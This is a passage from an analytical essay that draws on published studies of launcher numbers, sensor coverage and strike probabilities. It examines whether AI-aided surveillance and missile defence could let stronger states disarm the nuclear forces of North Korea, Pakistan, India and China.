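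The cost comparison should also include all the orbiting interceptors needed to keep one in range. The fast-burning North Korean case requires about 1,400 per missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost $140 million, far more than Pimpale's figure of $1 million for the missile. The ratio is better for the defence when missiles are far apart, because the same fleet can guard against launches from many places. Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem, and Pimpale's case for them is stronger. He thinks AI could cut their price from about $70 million to $3 million, and that each could carry tens of small vehicles to hit separate targets.

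Even cheap designs take time to build. Pimpale allows three to five years for a defence capable of stopping a weakened retaliation, and a rival could see the satellites and interceptor fields during that time. Factories and rocket launches would limit the speed of deployment, since AI could speed up design much more than production. No one could test the whole system against a real salvo with the enemy's own decoys before relying on it.

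The rival could use those years to build more missiles, shorten their burn time or add decoys. It could also bypass the defence with a nuclear torpedo like Russia's Poseidon or a smuggled bomb. Pimpale replies that the state with better AI would adapt faster, and that its defence would need to stop only the missiles left after a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, accepts that combining a first strike with missile defence might work, but says China could probably keep up because it has its own AI industry. It predicts that the smaller nuclear states would be much easier to disarm.

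Pimpale's argument therefore seems more persuasive for a small force than for Russia's or China's. The United States would not need 100,000 interceptors to stop two or three surviving missiles, and a poor state might struggle to improve its missiles as fast as a rich one improved its defences. But the poor state might not have to match every improvement. In the example with 40 interceptors, adding ten warheads raised the chance of one getting through from 34 to 99 per cent.

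## North Korea

North Korea is the obvious candidate to be exposed first, because it has the smallest arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states, it is poor, and its main enemy has the world's best sensors. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls it a prime example of a small nuclear power facing much stronger enemies capable of a first strike.

That view is probably right about North Korea's ability to hit the United States, which depends on perhaps ten to twenty missiles. It is less convincing about South Korea and Japan, which North Korea can target with more than 200 launchers. An attacker would have to find nearly all of them.

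### The force in 2026

North Korea has about 60 warheads and many more missiles. The figures below come from *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?*, a mid-2026 assessment by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country.

| Part of the force | Size | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | at least 10 | continental United States |
| Intermediate-range missiles on trucks | probably about 10 | Guam |
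| Short- and medium-range ballistic missiles on trucks | several hundred, with over 200 launchers | South Korea, Japan |
| Cruise missiles on trucks | unknown | South Korea, Japan |
| Cruise missiles on ships | 8 on each of four corvettes; perhaps 10–48 on each new destroyer | South Korea, Japan |
| Ballistic missiles on submarines | none operational | – |

The number of intercontinental missiles is disputed. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "10 or fewer". 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) found this surprisingly low. Parades up to February 2023 had shown 17 to 21 apparently complete launchers, and factory photographs up to May 2024 showed at least 27 more under construction. Some of the launchers on parade may have been mock-ups, or North Korea may be building launchers faster than missiles and warheads. An attacker with a 90 per cent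 chance of destroying each launcher would have a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all if there were ten, but only 12 per cent if there were twenty and less than 1 per cent if there were 45.

The newer intercontinental missiles, the Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19, burn solid fuel. According to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea*, this means launchers are exposed for less time and need fewer support vehicles. Joseph Bermudez, who analyses satellite images at CSIS, expects crews to arm their missiles in underground bunkers and then drive to a launch site chosen in advance. Any flat ground will do, and he says in WJCT's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* that a highway would be excellent. Sensors might therefore be able to detect the missile only during a short drive and the last few minutes before launch.

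North Korea has also tried other ways of hiding short-range missiles. In September 2021 it fired two from a train, which Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* interprets as an attempt to make the arsenal harder to destroy. It later tested launches from a silo and probably from a lakebed. 38 North treats all three methods as experiments, and none of them helps North Korea reach the United States.

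North Korea's missile submarine program is at an early stage. In 2023 it rolled out a converted diesel-electric submarine with ten missile tubes, which has not begun sea trials. In March 2025 the government showed a larger hull that it says will be nuclear-powered, though there is no public sign that it has built a submarine reactor. 38 North expects both types to be too noisy to escape American and South Korean anti-submarine forces in a war. They could shelter in defended waters near the coast, but North Korea's current naval missiles cannot even reach Guam from there. Submarines are also hard to hide in port. In 2020 a commercial radar satellite detected North Korea's test submarine under an awning that blocked the view of ordinary cameras (38 North, *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine*, 2020).

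### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to destroy the North's with conventional weapons if it believes a nuclear attack is imminent. In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), Bowers and Hiim describe three parts of its strategy. "Kill Chain" is the plan to find and strike the launchers first. A missile defence system is meant to stop any missiles that survive. If North Korea attacks anyway, South Korea intends to kill its leaders. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for automatic nuclear retaliation in response to this kind of threat.

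South Korea's original Kill Chain plan allowed thirty minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher. In 2018 a senior American general said that North Korea could launch in about twelve minutes. A ballistic missile takes about six minutes to fly 500 km, so South Korea might have only the other six to detect the launcher, conclude that it is about to fire, and order the strike. AI could speed up detection, but a leader would still have to decide in the minutes left whether to start a war.

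South Korea may also have too few weapons for a disarming strike. Bowers and Hiim estimated that its F-15K aircraft could deliver 86 cruise missiles in a first strike, and the army had 60 launchers for ground-based missiles. According to a South Korean news report, the aim was to destroy 70 per cent of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. That would help in a conventional war but fall far short of disarming the North.

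South Korea also could not watch all of North Korea continuously when Bowers and Hiim wrote. It was buying four Global Hawk drones and planned to launch four radar satellites between 2023 and 2025. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, told Bowers and Hiim that the United States had insisted on keeping control of surveillance because it feared that South Korea might draw it into a war. Good software is of limited use to a country that depends on an ally for data, so North Korea could be exposed to the United States well before it is exposed to South Korea alone.

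### How much of the road network sensors can watch

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) calculated how much of North Korea's road network American and allied sensors could see. They made a digital map of the roads and terrain, chose positions for drones and satellites, and worked out which stretches the mountains would hide. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse in a conflict.

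| Sensors | Share of roads in view | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | about 90% on a usable pass | passes as little as 24 minutes apart if the allies share their data |
| Four large drones outside North Korea | 54% | continuous flight 80 km from its territory |
| Four stealth drones inside North Korea | 84% | another sensor finds the vehicle first; the drone has five minutes to get into position and can see 50 km |
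| Both groups of drones | 97% | as above |

The drones could not watch all 97 per cent of the roads at once. Those outside the country would watch about half of the network continuously, while the stealth drones would only examine vehicles that other sensors had already found. In the interior, satellites or sensors hidden on the ground would have to make that first detection. A launcher moving at 20 km/h can drive 8 km in the 24 minutes between satellite passes. Lieber and Press accept that crews could move from shelter to shelter in these gaps, but say that they would need to know the satellites' orbits precisely and would have little margin for error.

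Having a road in view also does not guarantee finding a launcher on it. Satellite radar can show that a moving object is about the size of a truck, but identifying it as a launcher requires a closer look from stealth drones, which would have to survive over North Korea. The calculation also covers only roads, so the percentage does not account for launchers in tunnels.

AI could help identify and follow the vehicles in view, but it would not change the percentages, which depend on mountains and flight paths. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis doubted that anyone could combine so much data reliably and get the results to commanders in time. AI has weakened his objection about volume and speed more than his objection about reliability. Lewis also expected North Korea to develop countermeasures to whatever the United States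 built.

Lieber and Press reply that countermeasures have drawbacks. If crews avoid the coastal roads that drones can see from outside the country, they confine themselves to its north-central part, which makes the search easier. If they stop using their radios, they become easier to cut off from their leaders.

Ludvik thinks the article may exaggerate how vulnerable mobile launchers are, and points to the caveat in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as big as Russia or China. But this difference in size is a reason to expect North Korea to be exposed before either of them. It has about a fourteenth of Iran's area, and much of it is within range of sensors at sea or in South Korea.

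### Tunnels and launchers that look alike

CSIS has identified about 15 to 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases, some of them abandoned. Most lie in narrow dead-end valleys, with the launchers in underground shelters. Bowers and Hiim report thousands of hardened shelters across the country, for leaders and troops as well as missiles.

The valleys block the view from the side, but they may also leave the launchers only one road out. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* points out that strikes above a tunnel entrance could bury it in rubble. As in Iran, the trapped launchers might survive. Some tunnels are also awkward to attack because of where they are. The base at Yongnim, which probably houses intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles, is 242 km from South Korea but only 65 km from China.

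38 North notes that mobile missiles survived well in Iraq, Yemen and, to a lesser extent, Iran, and expects North Korea to improve its own methods after the latest war. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* argues that Iran's experience has shown the value of dispersal and underground storage. The comparison bodes well for the survival of North Korea's regional missiles. But Iran started with a large force, and if a similar share of ten intercontinental missiles survived, that might be only three or four.

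Another advantage of the regional missiles is that most can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If about 20 of the 60 warheads are for intercontinental and intermediate-range missiles, about 40 remain for everything else. Suppose each of these 40 is on a separate launcher in a force of 200. An attacker that cannot tell which launchers are nuclear has to attack all 200. If it has weapons in place to hit only 150 at once, and picks them at random, about ten nuclear launchers will escape even if every shot succeeds.

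The number of launchers is growing. In August 2024 Kim Jong Un announced the deployment of 250 new tactical missile launchers near the border, each able to carry four nuclear weapons, according to the Pacific Research Institute (2026). North Korea has far fewer than the 1,000 warheads needed to fill them, and it is unclear how many of these launchers 38 North includes in its total. Even empty or conventionally armed launchers make an attacker's job harder.

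Even buildings can be hard to identify in satellite images. In RFA's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026), analysts discuss new drive-through shelters near the border. Bermudez thinks they are probably for rocket artillery, mainly because the bends in the access roads look too tight for a large missile launcher. AI could make the same inference at hundreds of sites, but that would not reveal which vehicles carried nuclear warheads.

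It is also unclear where North Korea keeps its warheads in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda list none as deployed, whereas 38 North writes that most are almost certainly mounted on missiles. If the warheads are in a few depots, the country's hundreds of launchers would offer little protection against a surprise attack.

### Seoul as a hostage

Even an attacker that could find every nuclear launcher would have to consider the artillery threat to Seoul, which is about 50 km from North Korea's forward units. North Korea has deployed about 5,500 rocket launchers, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Likely to Learn Mine Warfare from U.S. Airstrikes on Iran*. Only the larger ones could reach the city from the North. Bowers and Hiim therefore argue that South Korea cannot plan to attack only the nuclear force, because it would have to fight the artillery at the same time, with many of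 the same aircraft and missiles.

Ludvik found that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this mainly to the small state's conventional forces, but also to alliances, norms and geography. AI does little to change these factors, so North Korea could lose the security of its nuclear arsenal and still be too dangerous to attack.

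North Korea's threat to shell Seoul deters attack best before a war. Once the shelling has begun, a strike on the nuclear launchers adds less risk to the city, and leaders may fear that North Korea will use its nuclear weapons anyway. Lieber and Press expect the temptation to strike to be strongest then. They also modelled the fallout from an American nuclear attack on hardened sites in North Korea, and found that accurate, low-yield weapons would kill few people away from the targets, whichever way the wind blew. This would remove one of South Korea's reasons for opposing such an attack, but any missiles that survived would still be a danger.

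### The United States could escape retaliation first

The next table shows the chance that at least one nuclear missile survives a first strike, if every missile is on its own launcher and the attacker's chances of destroying each are independent. The 40 regional missiles are those in the example above.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 intercontinental missiles | 20 intercontinental missiles | 40 regional missiles |
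|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

The real gap is probably wider. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 40 regional missiles, the attacker would need the same success rate against all 200 launchers that might be carrying them. If only a few intercontinental missiles survived, the United States could also fire several ground-based interceptors at each. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) concludes that 1,000 to 2,000 lightweight interceptors in orbit would offer essentially no protection. South Korea would have less than six minutes to react to a short-range missile, and its government said in 2018 that it could protect only strategic targets in Seoul and key airbases. Finally, nobody outside North Korea knows whether its intercontinental warheads would survive re-entry, which is less severe at shorter ranges.

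An American president might therefore believe that a strike on North Korea would put no American city at serious risk, while South Korea and Japan would still be exposed to retaliation. By the academic standard, North Korea would still have a second-strike capability against its neighbours and the American forces based there. Whether that deterred the United States would depend on how much the president valued allied cities and American troops abroad.

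The effect could be to strengthen or weaken the alliance. Bowers and Hiim describe an old South Korean fear that the United States would not risk a West Coast city to save Seoul. If North Korea could no longer hit the West Coast, an American promise to defend Seoul would be easier to believe. But South Koreans would also have more reason to fear that the United States would attack North Korea and they would suffer the retaliation.

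North Korea may be able to close the gap by building more intercontinental missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects it to have 50 by 2035, and 38 North thinks it could have many more if it chose. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would almost never destroy them all, and even at 99 per cent there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one survived. The United States would therefore have its best chance of a disarming strike in the next few years, before most of those missiles exist. North Korea would also need more warheads, because moving them from its regional missiles would make those missiles easier to eliminate.

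## India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have arsenals of about the same size, so neither has an advantage close to the one the United States has over North Korea. But Pakistan is in more danger, because India is richer, has more territory in which to hide its weapons, and has begun sending missile submarines to sea. Several former officials who helped run India's nuclear policy have also written about destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons in a first strike.

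### Two arsenals that mostly stay in storage

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan has about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. Most of its launchers are trucks. Using satellite images, the team has found at least six bases that may house them, including Gujranwala, about 60 km from India, and Pano Aqil, 85 km away. Pakistan also has Mirage fighter-bombers at two airfields. It has no operational nuclear weapons at sea. It last announced a test of its submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, in 2018. The eight submarines it is buying from China, which might one day carry the missile, are behind schedule.

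Pakistan keeps its warheads away from the launchers, and possibly in pieces. In 2013 Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of its missile complex, said that Pakistan stored each weapon in three or four parts, each in a different place, and would assemble it only at the last moment. This makes a weapon harder to steal but easier to disable, because losing any one part is enough. If each of three stores has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the weapon has a 73 per cent chance of remaining usable, unless there are spare parts elsewhere. The practice may have changed. In 2024 Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises Pakistan's nuclear command, described the country's nuclear capability as "operationally ready".

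India has about 190 warheads and is moving its land-based missiles into canisters, sealed tubes that protect and launch them. Missiles in canisters often have their warheads already fitted. Kristensen and Korda still count all of India's land-based warheads as stored. But former officers of India's nuclear command told Clary and Narang (*India's Counterforce Temptations*, 2019) that some land-based missiles were at very high readiness even in peacetime. If they are right, Pakistan might see no preparations before an Indian attack.

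### What India can see of Pakistan

In 2003 India's best satellites could make out details about 6 metres across, a resolution almost useless for finding trucks. By 2018, according to Clary and Narang, India had at least six satellites that could resolve a metre or less, enough to tell one type of missile from another. It also had two radar satellites and could buy commercial images. The American company Planet had about 150 small satellites that photographed the same places daily. Their pictures were coarser, but good enough to show whether support vehicles were present at a missile base.

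AI could count the vehicles at every known garrison each day and report when one emptied. Working out where the launchers had gone would be much harder. With one picture a day, the latest is 12 hours old on average. In 12 hours, a launcher driving at 20 km/h could get anywhere within 240 km of where it was last seen, an area equal to about a fifth of Pakistan.

India would need drones to fill the gap. Its Israeli-made Herons have a range of 1,000 km and could circle over almost any part of Pakistan. A Heron can carry radar that detects moving vehicles and then takes a detailed image of one as it drives. Clary and Narang suggest that a single drone could watch a large storage site and follow every launcher that left. Pakistan could guard the site with anti-aircraft missiles, but a new battery in empty country would attract attention. The drones would also have to survive, and Pakistan's air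 force would still be working at the start of a war. Iran shot down several Israeli drones even after it had lost control of its airspace.

The warheads are harder to locate than the trucks. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2016 that Pakistan probably stored them at secure sites that outside analysts had not identified. Indian intelligence may know more. AI might help find them, because Pakistan seems to reuse designs for its storage areas. Kristensen and colleagues describe nearly identical storage areas at Gujranwala and Pano Aqil, each with a reinforced bunker and a covered passage to a loading hall. A program trained on those two could search the country for others. Its results would not show whether a bunker held warheads, conventional missiles or nothing.

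Most of these details about Indian sensors date from 2018, and India has probably improved its sensors since. India may also receive intelligence from partners such as Israel. Like South Korea, India would become much more dangerous to its neighbour if the United States shared live data during a war, though sharing it would make the United States a party to a disarming strike.

### How short distances affect the attack

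An Indian ballistic missile fired from near the border could reach Pano Aqil in less than six minutes, so crews could escape only if they left before the attack began.

Pakistan's nuclear command is also close to India. The Strategic Plans Division, which controls the storage and movement of the weapons and carries out decisions to use them, has its headquarters within 150 km of the border. So do all three armed services. India could strike these headquarters with short-range missiles that it would also use in a conventional war, and Pakistan might not know which kind of attack was coming.

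Distance is less of a problem for India. Pakistan's longest-range operational missile, the Shaheen-II, can fly 1,500 to 2,000 km, so Indian launchers in the far south and east are difficult to reach. Kidwai has boasted that "there is no place for India's strategic weapons to hide". The Shaheen-III, which has a range of 2,750 km, would come closest to making this true, but Pakistan is still testing it. Even with that missile, Pakistan would have to find the launchers, which is harder than reaching them.

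Pakistan's proximity also makes a nuclear attack on it more dangerous for India. Clary and Narang estimate that a 10-kiloton explosion at the centre of the Sargodha air base would kill fewer than 35,000 people, but that a weapon large enough to destroy aircraft around the base's edges would kill nearly 400,000. Sargodha is far enough from the border that the fallout might hardly affect Indians, but attacks on many of the other sites would probably contaminate Indian territory.

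### More targets than India can easily attack

India would probably begin by attacking the Pakistani missiles that can reach its large cities. Clary and Narang estimate that Pakistan has several dozen long-range weapons and consider a case in which India destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving about five. If India's interceptors had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would be a 67 per cent chance of at least one getting through. India's defence research agency has claimed an interception rate of 99.8 per cent, which would lower the chance to 1 per cent, but Clary and Narang don't find the claim credible.

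Pakistan's aircraft would add many targets if they dispersed in time. Clary and Narang allow two warheads for each of the air force's 11 main bases and one for each of 24 other long runways. Adding one for each of the 43 shorter runways that the Mirage may be able to use brings the total to 89, nearly half of India's present stockpile. That total excludes trucks, tunnels and the motorways where Pakistani pilots practise landing. India could hit some of the airfields with conventional missiles, but it would also want to keep nuclear warheads in reserve for China.

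Attacking tunnels could take still more warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count at least ten underground entrances at Sargodha. Without a plan of the interior, India might have to attack each entrance separately. The tunnels might be empty, but India could not safely ignore them because they might hold dozens of launchers.

Suppose Pakistan keeps all its warheads in ten depots in peacetime (the real number is not public) and moves its long-range weapons onto 50 separate launchers in a crisis. If India's chance of destroying each target is independent of the others, its chances of destroying all of them are as follows.

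| Chance of destroying each target | 10 depots | 50 dispersed launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Better sensors help against both depots and launchers, but surprise matters more at the lower success rate. If India had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each target, it would have a real chance of destroying all the depots but almost no chance of destroying all the launchers.

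### Is India planning for a disarming strike?

India's official policy is no first use, meaning it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Clary and Narang argue that it has nevertheless been developing the means to strike Pakistan's long-range weapons first. They trace this to the difficulty of responding to Pakistan's Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile first tested in 2011 and meant for use against invading troops. If Pakistan fired one, India's doctrine calls for massive retaliation, but few people believe that an Indian leader would destroy Pakistani cities over an attack on soldiers inside Pakistan. A small nuclear response would leave Pakistan with the long-range missiles to destroy Indian cities. Destroying those missiles first seems to avoid both problems.

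The evidence comes from former senior officials and from India's military equipment. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to carry out "a comprehensive first strike". He also described a grey area in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. B.S. Nagal, a former commander of the nuclear forces, went further and argued openly for a first-use policy, provided India could track the enemy's weapons in real time, at night and in any weather. India has also bought or developed more accurate missiles, better surveillance and missile defences, which Clary and Narang think exceed what a purely retaliatory force needs.

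According to War on the Rocks, critics doubted that India was changing its strategy, that it had the means to carry out such a strike, or that the change would be destabilising. Clary and Narang consider two other explanations. Indian scientists may have built whatever they could without a plan, or the hints may be a bluff to make Pakistan spend money it cannot afford. They think both are less likely, because India is too poor to fund such systems for no purpose and a bluff that made Pakistan put its weapons on higher alert would endanger India too.

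The critics' first doubt is reasonable, because accurate missiles and good satellites are also useful in a conventional war, and most of the officials spoke after they had retired. Clary and Narang largely share the second doubt. In a policy brief based on the article, they write that India is "far from achieving" the ability to disarm Pakistan (Clary and Narang, 2019). They also expect Pakistan to be able to add and disperse weapons faster than India can learn to find them.

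India would have its best chance of destroying Pakistan's warheads in peacetime, when they are in storage. But Menon's scenarios begin when Pakistan has used a nuclear weapon or is about to, and by then many of the weapons would have left their depots. India could strike before they moved only by attacking much earlier, on much weaker evidence that Pakistan intended to fire.

### The fighting in May 2025

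On 22 April 2025, terrorists attacked Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded in May with conventional missile strikes on Pakistani military sites, and Pakistan fired back. The United States brokered a ceasefire after 88 hours, according to The Wire. Kristensen and Korda write that India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles.

Pakistan's repair contracts later showed which bases had been damaged. They included Masroor, near Karachi, which houses Mirages and may have underground weapons storage, and Sargodha, where the runway needed repairs. Sargodha lies beside the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan once tested nuclear weapon components and where the tunnel entrances are. Videos by local people suggested at least one explosion in the hills, apparently without serious damage. An Indian air marshal denied targeting the site or knowing what was there. Kristensen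 and colleagues think the explosion may have been unintentional.

The strikes showed that India could damage known bases deep inside Pakistan with conventional weapons. They provide little evidence about whether it could find hidden nuclear weapons, because airfields don't move. Cratering a runway also doesn't destroy the aircraft beside it or a bomb in a bunker. Kristensen and colleagues report no attack by either side on mobile nuclear launchers.

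The aircraft still look like the most exposed part of Pakistan's arsenal. They use a few airfields that India has good reasons to bomb in any war, so a long conventional campaign could wear down the nuclear force even if India never decided to disarm Pakistan. Pakistani leaders would then have to guess whether India had meant to weaken that force.

Afterwards both governments played down the nuclear danger. Pakistan's prime minister had reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, on 10 May. The defence minister first called the use of these weapons a very distant possibility and then denied that the meeting had taken place. Pakistan had tested a nuclear-capable missile a week before the reported meeting, but a Stimson Center study quoted by Kristensen and colleagues found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises.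 Kristensen and Korda credit both sides with deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, but they also think the conflict increased the risk that a future one will escalate quickly.

### What India's submarines can and cannot protect

India commissioned its third missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026. The Carnegie analyst Dinakar Peri, cited in *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (Clarke, 2026), says a navy needs at least three to keep one always at sea, because the other two will be in maintenance or transit. Kristensen and Korda describe India's patrols as occasional, so an attacker could wait until every submarine is in port. Crews and equipment are also fairly new. An accident in 2017 put the first submarine, INS Arihant, out of action for large-scale repairs.

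When an Indian submarine does go to sea, a Pakistani strike has almost no chance of disarming India, because Pakistan would have to find the submarine and destroy India's land-based missiles at the same time. The estimate of 12 deployed warheads matches the number of K-15 missiles that one of India's two older submarines can carry, and 12 warheads could destroy several Pakistani cities.

India's submarines offer no such protection against China. The K-15 missile flies only about 700 km, so a submarine carrying it would have to leave the Indian Ocean and sail thousands of kilometres to threaten a large Chinese city. The K-4, with a range of 3,500 km, needs more tests. According to *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea*, in the magazine India's World, Beijing is about 3,200 km from the northern Bay of Bengal, so a submarine with K-4s could reach it only from a narrow area. That area would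 extend at most 300 km from north to south. Even if it were 1,000 km wide, it would be a tenth of the size of the patrol areas in Stefanick's calculations, and Chinese forces hunting for the submarine would know where to look. A submarine would have more room if India were content to threaten cities in south-western China, such as Kunming or Chengdu, which are much closer.

On land, too, India has fewer launchers it can use against China than against Pakistan, because its 88 launchers include short-range types that cannot reach important Chinese targets. The recently fielded Agni-V can reach them and carry several warheads, but adding warheads to a missile does not increase the number of launchers China has to find. China has more than three times as many warheads as India and many types of missile that can reach India. Bommakanti and Desai (2021), in *China's Nuclear Ambiguity and its Implications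 for India*, note that the DF-21A alone covers New Delhi and other northern cities. Some Chinese missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so India might not know whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

China may have little reason to attempt a disarming strike against India. Clary and Narang think war between the two is unlikely to become large, and China has a no-first-use policy. They also consider China's arsenal too large and mobile for India to destroy. India therefore depends on Chinese restraint more than one would expect from its 190 warheads, at least until the K-4 missile enters service.

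### The United States and Pakistan

The United States has a better chance than India of finding Pakistan's weapons, and more than enough warheads to attack them. Pakistan has no missile that can reach the American mainland, and in January 2025 American officials estimated that it was "several years to a decade" from having one. If security depends on being able to retaliate against an attacker's own cities, Pakistan is already fully exposed to the United States, with or without AI. It could still strike American forces within range of its missiles.

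Pakistan's exposure to the United States matters less than it would if the two countries were enemies. In a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022), Clary writes that American counterforce abilities worry Pakistan much less than they worry Russia, China or North Korea. An American operation would more plausibly follow a collapse of control inside Pakistan. Kristensen and colleagues cite reports that the Pentagon has drawn up plans to remove the weapons in that case. The operation would still have to find every warhead, but the danger would be that militants got hold of one. Storing weapons in parts would allow more time to recover them, since a single part would not give militants a working bomb.

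### Pakistan is exposed before India

India's threat to Pakistan comes first among the dangers that AI could change. To pose a serious threat, India would have to locate nearly all of Pakistan's depots, or its long-range launchers as they left their bases, and strike before Pakistan finished dispersing. The depots are the more realistic target, because they stay in one place and India has had decades to look for them. AI could make that search much faster. It would help less once the launchers were on the road, unless Indian drones could keep flying over Pakistan.

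India's exposure to China comes next, and India can reduce it by fielding a longer-range missile on its existing submarines. Pakistan has no similarly quick option at sea. Even if it armed its new submarines with the Babur-3, they would have to leave Pakistani waters to threaten a major Indian city, because the missile's range is 450 km. Pakistan's best protection is to move its warheads out of storage earlier. This would leave India with many more targets to strike, but it would also put nuclear weapons on the roads of a country with armed militants.

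An exposed arsenal does not make an attack inevitable. Clary counts 21 years between India's first nuclear device and its first mobile or otherwise protected missile, and 19 years for Pakistan. Neither tried to disarm the other in that time, although they fought a war in 1999. But India's satellites were poor then, so an Indian leader who wanted to attack could not have had much confidence in a list of targets.

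## China

China has the largest nuclear arsenal after those of Russia and the United States, and its main nuclear rival, the United States, has the best sensors of any country. Analysts on both sides have been modelling an American strike on China's missiles for about two decades. In the older models, China had little margin. It has since built many more launchers than analysts assumed in those models, but it still keeps most of its warheads in storage.

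### Twenty launchers against 21 radar satellites

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied the DF-31, China's first truck-mounted intercontinental missile. Li assumed that China had 20 launchers and no effective early-warning system. Li first asked whether a launcher could escape by driving away if the United States knew its location.

An American submarine fires from 4,000 km away, and its missile arrives in 14 minutes, or 0.23 hours. A launcher moving at v km/h could by then be anywhere within 0.23v km. Li counted only the roads inside that circle, because the truck weighs about 56 tonnes and has to stay on them. China had an average of 0.17 km of road per square kilometre. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 km, so each one covers up to 5.75 km of road. The number of warheads needed for each launcher is therefore

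n = 0.17π(0.23v)² / 5.75 ≈ 0.0049v².

If the roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole circle the launcher could have reached, n, the number of warheads needed to destroy it, rises to about 0.01v², where v is its speed in km/h. Destroying one launcher takes two to four warheads at 20 km/h and 40 to 80 at 90 km/h, a speed Li thought technically challenging for such a truck. Even at the higher speed, 20 launchers would use up at most 1,600 warheads, and American submarines had 1,632 of the right type. Li concluded that moving was not enough and that the launchers had to avoid being found.

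Li also considered whether satellites could keep track of the vehicles. The United States was planning a fleet of 21 radar satellites that would detect moving vehicles by the Doppler effect, a shift in the frequency of waves reflected by something moving towards or away from the radar. Li found several cheap ways to defeat this method of detection.

Buildings 10 metres high beside the road would hide a launcher whenever the satellite was less than 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the radar cannot detect the launcher because the ground directly below the satellite reflects too strongly. The satellite would therefore have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher, and trees on both sides of the road would reduce that chance to almost zero. The radar also loses a launcher driving at right angles to its line of sight, usually for 36 to 100 seconds, because the launcher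 is moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. If that happens at a busy junction, the radar cannot distinguish the launcher from other vehicles leaving the junction.

China could also put the truck in a flat-sided box that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. This would reduce the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. Li calculated how many satellites the United States would then need.

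| Radar cross-section of the launcher | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 m² (no box) | 21 |
| 2 m² | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

AI weakens the trick at the junction most. A program could compare the size, speed and likely route of each vehicle before and after the gap, and check the best match against data from other sensors. It would not help where trees hide the vehicles. The box is a weaker defence than it was, because a fleet of 200 satellites no longer seems absurd. However, radar satellites need much more power than the small camera satellites that companies launch by the hundred.

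### What a strike might have left in 2015

Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, considered all the ways China could retaliate against the American mainland. China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on trucks.

They asked whether the United States could limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, and gave a range for how much damage would still count as success. The range runs from ten Chinese warheads hitting ten cities to the equivalent of 40 one-megaton warheads, enough to kill about a fifth of Americans. They agree that the prospect of losing even one city would deter almost any American leader from starting a war, but the range is meant for a leader who believes a Chinese attack is coming anyway.

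The silos offered China almost no protection. Glaser and Fetter calculated a 55 to 95 per cent chance that no silo missile would survive an attack, and at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than one would. The attack would take only 10 submarine-launched missiles or 40 land-based ones.

The trucks were a harder target. If the United States could locate all 25 and they stayed still for half an hour, 25 weapons might be enough to destroy them. If they were moving along roads in predictable directions, the United States would need 100 to 300. The missile is ten times as heavy as a Scud, its launcher is the largest vehicle on Chinese roads, and it travels with a convoy. Analysts using commercial satellite images had also found many of the prepared launch sites, which have a distinctive loop where the truck turns around. The United States could destroy those sites in advance, so crews would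 need to be able to fire from elsewhere.

Even so, Glaser and Fetter expected China to succeed in hiding its launchers, provided that they left their bases with warheads early in a crisis, could fire from unprepared sites, and had crews who were good at avoiding detection. They put the cost of adequate radar coverage at $100 billion or more. They were more worried about small camera satellites, some of which cost only about $100,000 each to build and launch. A huge fleet of these might soon photograph the whole Earth almost continuously, though only in daylight and clear weather. Nobody could employ enough people to search all those images for launchers, so better image recognition would make a large difference here.

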